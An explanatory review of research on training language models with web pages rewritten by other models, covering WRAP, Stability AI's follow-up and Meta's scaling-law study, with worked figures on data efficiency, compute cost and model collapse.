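# Training language models on rephrased web text: data efficiency and the risk of model collapse

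## Raw web text, rephrased text and how they are compared

A language model learns most of what it knows during pre-training, the first and largest stage of its training, when it learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. A token is a word or part of a word, averaging about 0.8 of a word in English. Most of the text comes from the web. In the last few years, developers have also used other models to rewrite web pages and have trained on the rewrites, usually alongside the original pages. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) calls such rewrites a standard ingredient of pre-training corpora. Published results can look contradictory, partly because researchers compare different things under the same name, so this section starts by defining the terms.

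### From crawl to corpus

The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a count at almost every step from archive to training set. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents and extracted the plain text from the HTML. They then used filters that needed little compute to drop pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were very short or very long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and pages that a classifier did not recognise as English. This removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion. Exact copies made up 67% of those, and deleting them left 12.8 billion. The developers next removed near-copies, such as one article under several site headers, which made up 23% of the remainder. Finally, they cut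 passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across the corpus, which removed 14% of the remaining text.

The remaining 9.7 billion documents were under 4% of the starting number and contained about eight trillion tokens. The developers scored them for quality with another classifier and favoured those with higher scores. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion web pages, roughly one in eighty of those crawled.

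Most of this shrinkage does little harm, because a model learns little from a second copy of a page. Filtering for quality, however, can lose useful information. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate that developers can train on between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without significantly hurting the model. The rest includes badly written pages that contain real information, and these are one obvious target for rewriting.

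Raw text is text that has come through such a pipeline without a model rewriting it. It can still include pages written by AI, so Roberts and colleagues kept only pages archived before 2023 as their natural text.

Good text is also growing far more slowly than the computation available to train on it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 3% a year for web text and a fourfold yearly increase in pre-training computation. Over five years, that is 16% more text and about a thousand times more computation. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web held 510 trillion tokens in 2024, with an interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. They put the largest training sets at about 10 trillion tokens, growing 2.4-fold a year, and forecast that training sets would match the usable stock of text between 2026 and 2032. The interval is wide, but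 at that growth rate its sixteenfold range corresponds to little more than three years. Developers can also train on the same text for several full passes, or epochs, though the benefit eventually runs out.

### What rephrasing does to a page

Rephrasing means having a model rewrite an existing document in another style or format while keeping its content. The model that rewrites is the generator, the original page is the source document, and the synthetic share is the fraction of training tokens that a model wrote. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) used a 7-billion-parameter generator to rephrase passages of at most 300 tokens, because longer ones tended to lose information when rephrased. The prompts asked for four styles: language for a toddler, Wikipedia-like English, terse scholarly prose, and questions with answers.

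Here is an invented web paragraph of the kind a crawler picks up:

> UPDATE!! footbridge at Tolley Mill open again (finally lol). shut since the flood in feb 2019, council put new oak decking on and its 12 people max at once now, used to be 20. NO bikes. parking still behind the chapel 2 quid. More walks | Share | Print

In Wikipedia style it might become:

> The footbridge at Tolley Mill reopened after the council laid new oak decking. It had been out of use since a flood in February 2019. The bridge carries at most twelve people at a time, down from twenty, and cyclists may not cross it.

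And as questions and answers, run together:

> Why did the footbridge at Tolley Mill close? A flood damaged it in February 2019. What did the council replace? It replaced the decking with new oak. How many people may cross at once? The limit is twelve, down from twenty. Can I cycle across? No.

Both rewrites remove the typos and menu links and present the facts in plain sentences, as intended. But both also omit the car park behind the chapel and its price, and the second states that the flood damaged the bridge, which the original only implies. Faithfulness is the degree to which a rewrite keeps its source's content without omissions, contradictions or inventions.

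Similar slips appear in the real samples that Maini and colleagues print. In one, a promise to save survey answers anonymously becomes a promise to keep them confidential, which is not the same thing. In another, a garbled car advertisement breaks off after "rated 8.4 by The", and the generator adds the name of a reviewing site.

In generation from scratch, the generator writes a new text from a topic or an outline, without a source document. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, made synthetic textbooks this way, giving the generator keywords from Common Crawl and asking for chapters with definitions, worked examples and exercises. The method can produce dense teaching material on any subject, but the facts have to come from the generator. Somebody also has to choose the topics, which makes it easy to end up tailoring the text to the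 evaluation benchmarks. Rephrasing takes both the facts and the range of topics from the web, so a much smaller and cheaper generator is enough.

### Loss, perplexity and benchmark scores

Researchers first measure what a model has learned by testing how well it predicts text it has not seen. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next. Loss is the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in twenty has a loss of 3.0. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, 20 in this example, and can be read as the number of equally likely candidates for the next token. Some papers report bits per byte, which is the same quantity calculated with base-two logarithms and divided by bytes of text instead of tokens. Lower is better for all three measures.

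The measured effect of rephrasing depends heavily on which text is held out for testing. When Maini and colleagues added rewrites of C4, a web corpus, to C4 itself, their models got slightly worse at predicting C4, by less than one point of perplexity, but much better at predicting a collection of 21 other kinds of text. They argued that C4 was the wrong test because a model trained on two kinds of text is not optimised for just one of them. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), by contrast, hold in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* that modelling the original web text is the core problem of pre-training. They judge a method by its in-distribution loss, the loss on held-out text of the same kind as the raw training text. This is the stricter test for rephrasing, since no rewrite resembles the test text in style. But loss is an average over millions of tokens, so a model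 could forget a fact that appears on three web pages without visibly changing the average.

Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right on a fixed test, say of school science or reading comprehension. It is closer to what people want from a model, but easier to inflate. Many benchmarks consist of short questions with short answers, a format that most web text doesn't share. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, estimates in *BeyondWeb* (2025) that conversational dialogue makes up less than 2.7% of internet text. Its researchers raised the conversational share of the training data from 3.67% to 50%, holding the amount and quality of data constant. Benchmark performance rose by up to 0.9 percentage points, with little further gain beyond a share of 20%. So some of the gain from question-and-answer rewrites may come from familiarity with the format. *How Can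 We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) warns against confusing general data quality with "benchmark-format alignment". The *Olmo 3* developers kept question-and-answer data out of the main pre-training stage, partly because its outsized effect on test results would have made it harder to compare other sources.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that for models of 14 to 600 million parameters, a single curve predicted benchmark results from loss on held-out text, whether the models had trained on repeated or paraphrased text. In Roberts and colleagues' results, however, the best training mix depended on the test text. At their largest training budget, the best synthetic share was about a third when they tested on general web text, but for mathematics and code they estimated that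 it was best to train on rewrites alone. They suggest that the generator had trained on better mathematics and code than their raw corpus contained, and passed some of that on. Loss on web text and loss on a mathematics test could therefore rank the same two training mixes in opposite orders.

### Three different comparisons

"Does rephrased text help?" can mean any of the following.

| Comparison | What stays equal | Raw-text baseline | What a win for rewrites means |
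| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrites instead of raw text | Number of training tokens | Raw pages only | A rewritten token teaches more than a raw one |
| Rewrites added, same training length | Number of training tokens | Raw pages only, all fresh | Some rewrites are worth more than the fresh pages they push out |
| Rewrites added, real text fixed | The stock of real text, with computation plentiful | The same pages, repeated as often as it helps | Rewriting a page gets more out of it than rereading it |

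In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, whether rephrased text outperformed raw text depended on the baseline and on whether the two were mixed. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each and averaged the scores on twelve benchmarks. Training only on web pages rewritten as tutorials gave a score of 12.32, compared with 13.77 for the strongest raw corpus, a filtered web collection called DCLM. An equal mix of tutorials and raw pages scored 14.30, higher than either alone. The raw pages from which the tutorials were generated scored only 11.82, so the tutorials alone did better than their own sources.

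The comparison that holds the real text fixed needs the most care, because a poorly tuned run on repeated text makes the rewrites look better than they are. The generator's training data matters too. Kim and colleagues allowed their model 200 million real tokens, but the rewrites came from Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on vastly more. Some of the gain could therefore come from knowledge outside those tokens, although their experiments suggest that this doesn't explain all of it. Roberts and colleagues removed this difference by training the generator on the same 5 billion real tokens as the final model. The mixtures with rewrites still beat the best run on repeated raw text at every model size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters.

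### Compute efficiency and data efficiency

Compute efficiency measures how much less computation training takes to reach the same result. Suppose a model with one billion parameters needs 90 billion tokens of raw text to reach a given loss, but only 30 billion tokens of a mixture that is one-third rewrites. The mixture is then three times as compute-efficient. Kang and colleagues report speed-ups of 5 to 10 times for a mixture of this kind at larger data budgets.

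That leaves out the computation needed for rewriting. Roberts and colleagues count six operations per parameter for every training token, and four per generator parameter for every rewritten token, two to read the source and two to write the new version. In the example, the raw run takes 5.4 × 10²⁰ operations. The mixed run takes 1.8 × 10²⁰ for training plus 0.7 × 10²⁰ for rewriting with a 1.7-billion-parameter generator, so the advantage falls from a factor of 3 to about 2.2. With a 7-billion-parameter generator it falls to about 1.2, which hardly justifies rewriting for a single model. A developer who trains many models on the same rewrites can divide the rewriting computation among them.

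Papers differ on whether they count the computation used for rewriting. Qin and colleagues leave it out, arguing that rewriting can happen separately from training. *RePro* (2025), which describes a small model trained to rewrite pages faithfully, makes a fairer comparison by giving its raw-text baseline as much computation as rewriting and training use together. The rewritten data still gave better results in all five task categories.

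Data efficiency is how many times more real text an ordinary training run would need to reach the same result. Usually nobody has that extra text to run the experiment, so researchers read the answer off a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size and amount of data. The common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted to many training runs. E is the loss that no amount of data or size removes. Given a loss, one solves for D.

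Kim and colleagues measured data efficiency using a data scaling law fitted to their own training recipe. With 200 million real tokens, repeated as many times as helped, their best 300-million-parameter model reached an in-distribution loss of 3.55, a perplexity of about 35. With 32 rewrites of every document, it reached 3.41, a perplexity of about 30. By their scaling law, the ordinary recipe would have needed about 296 million real tokens to reach that loss, 1.48 times as many, so the data efficiency is 1.48. The rewrites came to about 3.7 billion tokens, nearly forty generated tokens for each extra real token they replaced. That is a very poor use of computation when computation is scarce, but it may be worthwhile when text is scarce.

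### Two opposed expectations

The hope is that rephrasing gives a model cleaner and more varied training text. Maini and colleagues attribute their gains to higher quality and to a range of styles closer to the way people later test and use the model. For example, a fact that appears once on the web, badly written, can appear in training as an encyclopedia sentence and again as the answer to a question.

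One concern is that rephrased text is less varied than raw web text, because millions of people wrote the web, while a single model with a fixed prompt writes the rephrased version. When Niklaus and colleagues checked 10,000 rewrites by the model Qwen 3, they found that 7,619 began with the word "Problem". A model trained on such text sees less of the web's variety, and if its own output is used to train the next model, the loss of variety may compound into what researchers call model collapse. In-distribution loss, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary web pages, is one way to test whether this harm outweighs the benefit of cleaner text. As the synthetic share grows, the loss should rise if rephrasing mostly reduces variety, but fall, at least up to some share, if what the model learns from cleaner text carries over to ordinary pages.

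## WRAP: the first web-scale test of rephrasing

Maini and colleagues, working at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, ran the first test of rephrasing on a web-scale corpus. They posted their results in January 2024 and called the method WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training). DatologyAI traces the practice of rewriting source pages back to WRAP, and Kang and colleagues later used the same generator with adapted prompts. In the main experiment, a model trained on equal parts raw text and rewrites learned about three times as fast as one trained on raw text alone, and it answered more test questions correctly. It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from rephrasing itself, because the raw text was noisy and the rewrites resembled the tests.

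### Synthetic textbooks before WRAP

Earlier projects had generated training text from scratch. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) described phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter programming model from Microsoft. It trained on 6 billion tokens of selected web text and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of Python programming, which was a strong result for such a small model.

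Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, then applied the same approach to common sense and general knowledge. To train a new model, phi-1.5, they generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text on 20,000 topics. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on 95 billion tokens of filtered web text and code. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, phi-1.5 scored 44.4% and the comparison model 32.9%. On grade-school mathematics, phi-1.5 scored 40.2% and the comparison model under 3%.

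These gaps are large, but the two training sets differed in wording, format, subject matter and the source of their facts, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Li and colleagues credited "strategic topic selection". When Microsoft announced the next model, *Phi-2*, it said it had made the synthetic data specifically to teach common-sense reasoning and general knowledge, which is much of what the benchmarks test.

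Pratyush Maini, the first author of the WRAP paper, raised this problem in a critique of phi-1.5. He wrote that textbooks are all you need "if you know which exam you are preparing for". He thought the developers might have tailored the topics to the tests as a side effect of choosing them, but did not accuse them of doing so on purpose. He also measured phi-1.5's perplexity on the Pile, a public collection of many kinds of text, and found it 2.1 times as high as that of OPT-1.3B, an older model of similar size. When he had GPT-4 write 120 questions about internet slang, phi-1.5 did worse than a model trained on ordinary web text, although the questions were synthetic too.

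Cosmopedia, an open dataset from the company Hugging Face, came out shortly after the WRAP preprint and has the same difficulty. It contains 25 billion tokens of textbooks, blog posts and stories generated by the open model Mixtral. Hugging Face called prompt curation crucial for covering many topics with few duplicates. The project's documentation, as listed by Ecosyste.ms, includes a step that checks the text for word sequences shared with the benchmarks. This catches copied questions, but it wouldn't detect a choice of topics that suits the benchmarks.

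WRAP largely avoids this difficulty, because the web supplies the topics, though the researchers still choose the style.

### From a C4 page to a training mixture

The raw material was C4, an English corpus of about 170 billion tokens taken from Common Crawl with fairly light filtering. The procedure in the published version by Maini and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Split each document at sentence boundaries into passages of about 300 tokens.
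2. Give each passage to Mistral-7B, an open model already tuned to follow instructions, with a one-sentence request. For encyclopedic style, the request is for a paraphrase in "high quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia". For questions and answers, it is to convert the passage into a conversation with "Question:" and "Answer:" labels. The toddler and scholarly prompts follow the same pattern.
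3. Delete openings such as "Here's a paraphrase", and discard the rewrite if the unwanted wording can't be cut out cleanly. By manual inspection, fewer than 0.1% of sentences still had the problem afterwards.
4. Join the passages up again and train on stretches of 1,024 tokens.
5. Mix rewrites and raw text in equal parts, so that the model meets each page once as crawled and once rewritten.

WRAP keeps half of the training data raw because users' text contains typos and odd formatting, which a model trained only on clean prose may handle badly. The researchers largely took the equal split as given. Kang and colleagues later estimated that the best share of rewrites was closer to a third.

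The WRAP experiments used models of 128 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the largest trained for 300 billion tokens. The main WRAP model was trained on 85 billion tokens of C4 and as many tokens of question-and-answer rewrites, for a little under two passes. One raw-text baseline was trained on the same 85 billion tokens of C4 for about three and a half passes. Another was trained on all 170 billion tokens of C4. The second baseline is more informative because it had as much distinct text as the WRAP model and twice as much real text.

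### What the models gained

The threefold speed-up is measured by average accuracy on question-answering tests during training, and it excludes the time spent on rewriting. Its size also depends on how flat the accuracy curve for raw text is. Doubling the amount of C4 raised the final average by only 0.2 percentage points, and when extra training improves accuracy so little, even a modest gain corresponds to a large saving in training time.

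Maini and colleagues give different figures for the improvement in perplexity in the two versions of their paper. The abstract of the preprint gives more than 10% on average across parts of the Pile, the abstract of the version published in August 2024 gives more than 50%, and the body of both versions gives about 50%. On scientific papers and posts from the forum Hacker News, the mixture cut perplexity to nearly a third. The average is a weighted mean of perplexities, not of losses, so the few kinds of text with the highest perplexity can dominate it. If a model has a perplexity of 10 on one half of the test text and 60 on the other, cutting the 60 to 20 lowers the average by 57%, even though perplexity on the first half does not change.

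The accuracy results cover thirteen tests, which the models took without seeing any worked examples first. These are the averages for the 1.3-billion-parameter models, worked out from the published scores:

| Training text | Real tokens available | Average accuracy, 13 tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of C4 | 85 billion | 47.1% |
| All of C4 | 170 billion | 47.3% |
| RefinedWeb, a more strictly filtered web corpus | 320 billion | 48.2% |
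| Rewrites of half of C4, no raw text | 85 billion | 48.8% |
| Half of C4 plus its rewrites | 85 billion | 49.1% |

The gain of "more than 2%" is two percentage points over the model trained on the same raw pages. The lead is 1.9 points over the model trained on all of C4 and 0.9 points over the one trained on RefinedWeb. Better filtering of raw pages closes about half of the gap without any rewriting.

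Three tests account for about four-fifths of the lead over the model trained on all of C4: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and PubMedQA (questions about biomedical research). BoolQ scores were unstable, since the model trained on half of C4's raw text beat the one trained on all of it by 4.9 points. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, every model scored between 23.9% and 25.9%, about what guessing gives. Tests on models this small can't show much about specialised knowledge, and Maini and colleagues concluded that rewrites speed up learning but can't impart new knowledge.

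### Style or quality

Maini and colleagues attributed WRAP's gains to both the quality of the rewrites and their similarity to the style of the tests. Encyclopedic rewrites help separate these explanations because they clean up the prose without turning it into questions.

In a smaller experiment, the 1.3-billion-parameter models trained for 150 billion tokens, with 35 billion tokens of C4 as the raw text. Raw text alone gave an average of 45.9% on the thirteen tests. Adding question-and-answer rewrites raised the average to 48.3%, while adding Wikipedia-style rewrites left it about the same, at 45.6%. Both styles substantially lowered perplexity on the Pile. Combining them lowered it slightly further but brought no additional gain on the tests.

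The match between styles also matters for perplexity. Maini and colleagues trained 128-million-parameter models on raw text plus each of the four styles. No style was best on every kind of text, but question-and-answer rewrites helped on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Picking the best style for each kind of text in advance would have lowered perplexity by 16%. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a later Microsoft model whose synthetic data draws partly on filtered web pages, similarly argues that synthetic text is usually closer to the format in which people expect a model to answer.

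If familiarity with the format explains the gain, the gain should shrink when every model sees the format in the prompt. Maini and colleagues ran six tests this way, with 5 to 25 worked examples before each question. The WRAP model still led the C4 model, averaging 37.2% to 35.5%, with nearly all of the 1.7-point lead coming from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. But a public model of similar size trained on RefinedWeb scored 37.1%, and a 0.1-point difference in a single run is not meaningful. In this setting, rewriting noisy pages helped about as much as filtering them more strictly.

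Models trained only on question-and-answer rewrites averaged 47.9% on the tests, nearly matching the 48.3% for the mixture of rewrites and raw pages. But leaving out the raw pages sharply raised perplexity on many kinds of text in the Pile, including old books and philosophy papers. The researchers attributed this to the rewrites being too clean, with few of the special characters, tags and irregular layouts found in real documents.

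Another possibility is that any variation on a repeated text would help. The WRAP paper tested this by training a 350-million-parameter model for 15 billion tokens on only 1.5 billion tokens of C4, or about ten passes through the data. Some runs varied the text by swapping words for synonyms or deleting words at random. Models from these runs did much worse on the Pile than models trained on Wikipedia-style rewrites. So the benefit depends on rewording the passage, not just changing individual words, although the experiment can't show whether that is because of better prose, greater variety or something the generator added.

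The generator did not have to be large. The researchers compared rewrites from four models by training a 345-million-parameter model on each set. Rewrites from Qwen-1.8B and Mistral-7B gave lower perplexity than those from the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. T5-base, a much smaller model trained briefly to imitate Vicuna's rewrites, gave the weakest results, but even its rewrites improved on raw C4 alone. Rewriting still took more compute than the training run it was meant to shorten. Mistral wrote 3 million tokens an hour on one A100 graphics processor, so 85 billion tokens took about 25,000 processor-hours. The researchers estimated that training one 1.3-billion-parameter model takes about 6,000, although their stated training speed implies closer to 11,000. They point out that Qwen-1.8B writes three times as fast, that faster inference software could bring a similar speedup, and that many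 models can share one set of rewrites.

### Whether the generator's knowledge leaked in

Facts from Mistral's large training set could have ended up in the rewrites, which would make the comparison with raw text unfair.

Maini and colleagues checked whether the rewrites kept the meaning of the originals, using 1,000 documents. They measured how close each rewrite was to its original with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The pairs were closer than two random C4 documents or the two halves of one document. The researchers concluded that the rewrites kept the meaning without adding information.

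The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is not, because a rewrite that stays on its subject and adds one fact will still look very similar to its source. The paper's own samples contain such additions. One source page, a recipe for turkey burgers, breaks off when the cook adds the spices to the meat. Mistral's Wikipedia-style rewrite adds cooking times of about five minutes a side in the skillet and two to three more minutes under the broiler.

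The TruthfulQA result also suggests a leak. The model trained only on rewrites scored 44.0%, against 33.5% for the model trained on all of C4. Maini and colleagues suggest that the generator corrected misconceptions while rephrasing, which would mean that it passed knowledge to the new model. Without TruthfulQA, the mixture's lead falls from 1.9 to 1.4 points over all of C4, and from 0.9 to 0.6 over RefinedWeb. The leak probably doesn't explain the whole gain, but the similarity check can't show how much it could explain. Training the generator on the same real text as the final model, as Roberts and colleagues did later, is a much better control.

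### Better pages, smaller gains

Pieler, Bellagente and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels*, repeated the experiment at the company Stability AI. They used a newer version of Mistral-7B, passages of up to 350 tokens and a 1.6-billion-parameter model, which they trained on 100 billion tokens each time. They also tried two other web corpora. They looked through samples by hand and ranked CulturaX, a multilingual collection, below C4, and FineWeb-Edu, which a classifier had filtered for educational content, above it. The figures are average accuracy on seven English tests:

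| Source text | Raw text only | Equal mix with question-and-answer rewrites | Rewrites only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CulturaX (English) | 56.4% | 58.0% | 56.2% |
| C4 | 57.6% | 59.3% | 55.7% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 60.4% | 60.3% | 58.7% |

The mixture raised scores by 1.7 points for C4, close to what Maini and colleagues had found, and by 1.6 points for CulturaX, but it gave no gain for FineWeb-Edu. Pieler and colleagues concluded that rephrasing, at least as they did it, helps only low- and medium-quality English text. Training on raw FineWeb-Edu pages also gave a better score than training on C4 with its rewrites, so choosing better pages helped more than rephrasing worse ones.

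The evidence for a steady decline is weaker than the summary suggests. CulturaX and C4 gained almost the same amount, so in English the pattern depends on one corpus. Pieler and colleagues also used a simplified prompt for FineWeb-Edu and ran every experiment with a single random seed. Still, WRAP's smaller lead over RefinedWeb is consistent with that pattern.

Rephrasing also helped in other languages. With prompts translated into German, Spanish and Italian, a mixture of rewrites and raw text gained 3.7, 3.1 and 3.4 points over raw CulturaX, about twice as much as in English, and rewrites alone did about as well as the mixture. Pieler and colleagues attribute this to the poorer quality of the non-English pages. The gains are averages over only three tests, though, and more than half of each gain came from Lambada, in which a model must predict the last word of a passage.

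In English, rewrites leave out material that helps on the Lambada test. Training only on question-and-answer versions of C4 raised the ARC-Challenge score from 28.0% to 31.7% but cut the Lambada score from 48.2% to 37.3%. Adding the raw pages back raised the Lambada score to 49.0%. Every style of C4 rewrite, used alone, scored below raw C4 on the seven-test average, with gaps from 1.8 points for toddler language to 5.5 for scholarly prose. This contradicts Maini and colleagues' finding that rewrites alone beat raw C4 on their thirteen tests. The choice of tests may explain part of the contradiction, since the thirteen did not include Lambada.

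Pieler and colleagues also found no clear relation between the size of the generator and the benefit. Among three versions of Qwen2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the best results and the 7-billion-parameter model the worst. Mistral-7B beat all three by at least 0.6 points. Using a model to grade the rewrites and keeping only the best did not help either. The strictest filter kept 9 billion of 176 billion tokens of question-and-answer rewrites and halved the gain from mixing them into C4, perhaps because the model being trained had to read the remaining rewrites repeatedly.

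Finally, Pieler and colleagues tested whether the advantage would last after fine-tuning, in which they trained each model further on 200,000 chat conversations. This teaches all the models the question format. On one suite of tests, the models trained with rewrites kept a lead of 0.5 to 0.8 points, even for FineWeb-Edu. On a harder suite, rewrites gave no lead for CulturaX, and the C4 model with rewrites fell 1.7 points behind the one without, mostly because it followed instructions less well. The researchers take the surviving lead as a sign that the rewrites had not merely trained the models for the test format, but they call the overall results inconclusive. All these models are small, and a later study of rewritten web pages found that WRAP data can make a larger model worse.

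## Meta's thousand-model study of how much rephrased text to mix in

The WRAP experiments and their repetition at Stability AI compared single runs, usually with mixtures that were half rewrites, so they couldn't show whether half was a good share or how the benefit changes as training gets longer. In October 2025 Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, studied both questions by training more than 1,000 models of 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of text, using over 100,000 GPU hours. A mixture of one third rewrites and two thirds raw text did best. In long runs it needed only a fifth to a tenth as many tokens as raw text to reach the same loss. Rewrites alone were no better than raw text, and textbooks generated from scratch were much worse.

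### The texts and the test

The raw text was unfiltered English Common Crawl from RedPajama-v2, an open collection. RedPajama-v2 supplies quality scores for each page but leaves every page in, according to *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team.

Mistral-7B turned pages from this collection into three datasets. For the clean rewrites, it was prompted to write a full article with the same content in Wikipedia-like English. For the question-and-answer rewrites, it was prompted to write a list of pairs covering everything on the page. For the textbook dataset, it first outlined a ten-chapter book based on a page, aimed at one of four audiences ranging from grade-school pupils to field experts. It then wrote each chapter, about 450 tokens long, from the outline alone.

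The two kinds of rewrite averaged about 550 tokens, and the generator could read up to 2,000 tokens of the source at once, compared with about 300 in WRAP. Some of the printed samples have problems. One source page advertises a Porsche part with 100% more cooling area than the stock unit. In the question-and-answer version, the question is how much cooling area the stock unit has, and the answer is 100% more than the stock unit. The clean rewrite gets the facts right but adds a sentence at the end recommending the part. The sample textbook outline, on the Baltimore Orioles baseball team's spring training, lists Ed Smith Stadium and the Gulf Coast League as the team's two main training fields. The Gulf Coast League is a league, and the generator wrote the chapter from the outline alone.

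For each kind of synthetic text, Kang and colleagues trained models on raw text only, on synthetic text only, and on mixtures with 33% or 67% synthetic text. Every model read its training text once, so the raw-text baseline never repeated a page. They scored each model by its average loss on a set of Wikipedia articles and 14 English collections from the Pile, including books, patents, court opinions and research papers.

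### The fitted formula

For models of one billion parameters, Kang and colleagues summarised the results with a scaling law that leaves out the term for model size:

loss = B/D^β + E

The appendix doesn't give the unit of D, the number of training tokens, but only billions reproduce the crossing points that the paper reports. E is the loss that would remain for a model of this size with unlimited text, and it would be lower for a larger model. B is the gap between the loss and E after one billion tokens, where D^β equals 1. The exponent β sets how fast this gap closes, since training on ten times as much text divides it by 10^β. That is a 3.6-fold reduction for raw text, where β is 0.556, and a 3.1-fold reduction for the mixture with one third clean rewrites, where β is 0.487.

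Raw text therefore approaches its floor faster than the mixture does, but the mixture performs better because its floor is lower, 2.50 against 2.83.

The fitted coefficients in the appendix make it possible to work out how much text each mixture needs to reach a given loss. After 100 billion tokens of raw text, the formula gives 1.754/100^0.556 + 2.827, or 2.963. For the mixture with one third clean rewrites, the gap between that loss and the floor is 2.963 − 2.505 = 0.458. Setting 1.790/D^0.487 equal to 0.458 gives D ≈ 16.5, so 16.5 billion tokens of the mixture do the work of 100 billion tokens of raw text. The same calculation for all ten training texts gives this:

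| Training text | Floor (E) | Loss after 100 billion tokens | Billions of tokens to match 10 billion of raw text | Billions of tokens to match 100 billion of raw text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw text only | 2.83 | 2.96 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean rewrites only | 2.75 | 2.97 | 14.4 | 105 |
| 67% clean rewrites | 2.54 | 2.72 | 5.6 | 18.4 |
| 33% clean rewrites | 2.50 | 2.70 | 5.1 | 16.5 |
| Question-and-answer rewrites only | 2.70 | 2.95 | 13.0 | 86 |
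| 67% question-and-answer rewrites | 2.54 | 2.73 | 5.3 | 18.8 |
| 33% question-and-answer rewrites | 2.55 | 2.72 | 4.9 | 16.7 |
| Textbooks only | 3.27 | 3.65 | about 23,000 | never |
| 67% textbooks | 2.74 | 3.05 | 23 | 207 |
| 33% textbooks | 2.61 | 2.88 | 11.1 | 53 |

A model trained only on rewrites needs more text than one trained on raw pages to perform equally well in short runs, and about the same amount in long ones. Mixing rewrites with raw text helps at every length. After 100 billion tokens, a model trained only on textbooks has a perplexity of about 39, compared with about 19 for one trained on raw text. A mix that is one third textbooks does slightly worse than raw text in short runs, overtakes it at about 18 billion tokens and is well ahead by 100 billion.

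### What the runs measured and what the formula projects

The speed-up grows with the length of the raw run. By the fitted curves, the mixture with one third clean rewrites is 2 times faster at matching 10 billion tokens of raw text, 4 times at 50 billion, 6 times at 100 billion and 10 times at 200 billion. This is the "5-10x" in the paper's abstract, and it needs no extrapolation beyond the lengths the team trained.

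Kang and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 100 billion tokens. They then trained models for 200 billion tokens on six of the ten texts, including raw text and the mixtures with one third rewrites, and the predictions were off by 0.41% on average. The other four texts needed more rewritten text than the team had produced. The average error is about 0.012 in loss, which corresponds to roughly a quarter of the run's length because the raw-text curve is almost flat by then. So the speed-up at 200 billion tokens could easily be 8 or 12 instead of 10.

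The paper's longest run used 200 billion tokens, and it projects the curves forty times further, to 8 trillion. Taken literally, the formula implies that training on the mixture would be about 250 times faster at that length, because 34 billion tokens of the mixture would already reach a loss that no amount of raw text could. This speed-up is a poor guide to real training because it measures the horizontal distance between the two curves, which grows without limit once they level off at different heights. The mixture's advantage in loss grows only from 0.23 at 10 billion tokens to 0.31 at 8 trillion.

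The speed-up also excludes the computation used for rewriting. By Roberts and colleagues' count of operations, generating the 5.4 billion rewritten tokens in the 16.5-billion-token mixture takes more computation than training the model on the whole mixture. For a single one-billion-parameter model, including the rewriting cuts the sixfold saving to about 2.4-fold and the tenfold saving to about fourfold.

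### The best share

To find the best share of synthetic data more precisely, Kang and colleagues trained about 400 more models, with 200 million to 1 billion parameters, on 1 to 50 billion tokens. They tried shares of 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 20, 50 and 100%.

For clean rewrites, the best share was about 30% at every size and length. For question-and-answer rewrites, the best share fell from about 50% in the smallest configurations towards 30% in the largest. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small configurations and rose with scale, but generally stayed below the share for rewrites.

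None of the ten shares lies between 20% and 50%, so the 30% figure must come from interpolation or from the 33% mixtures in the main experiments, and the paper doesn't say which. The exact value probably matters little for rewrites. After 100 billion tokens, going from 33% to 67% clean rewrites raises the loss by 0.02, while dropping the rewrites altogether raises it by 0.27. The loss changes little over a wide range around the optimum, so WRAP's even split did little harm.

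Kang and colleagues also state that the 67% mixtures were marginally better than the 33% mixtures at larger data budgets. Their coefficients don't support this for clean rewrites, where 33% remains better up to 8 trillion tokens. For question-and-answer rewrites, 67% becomes better only after more than a trillion tokens, and then by less than 0.01.

### Larger models

In a second set of fits, the team held the text at 50 billion tokens and varied the size of the model. The formula has the same form, loss = A/N^α + E, where N is the number of parameters and E is here the loss that would remain if an infinitely large model were trained on only those 50 billion tokens. The team fitted it to models of up to 2 billion parameters and checked it on models of 3 billion, where the predictions were off by 0.30%.

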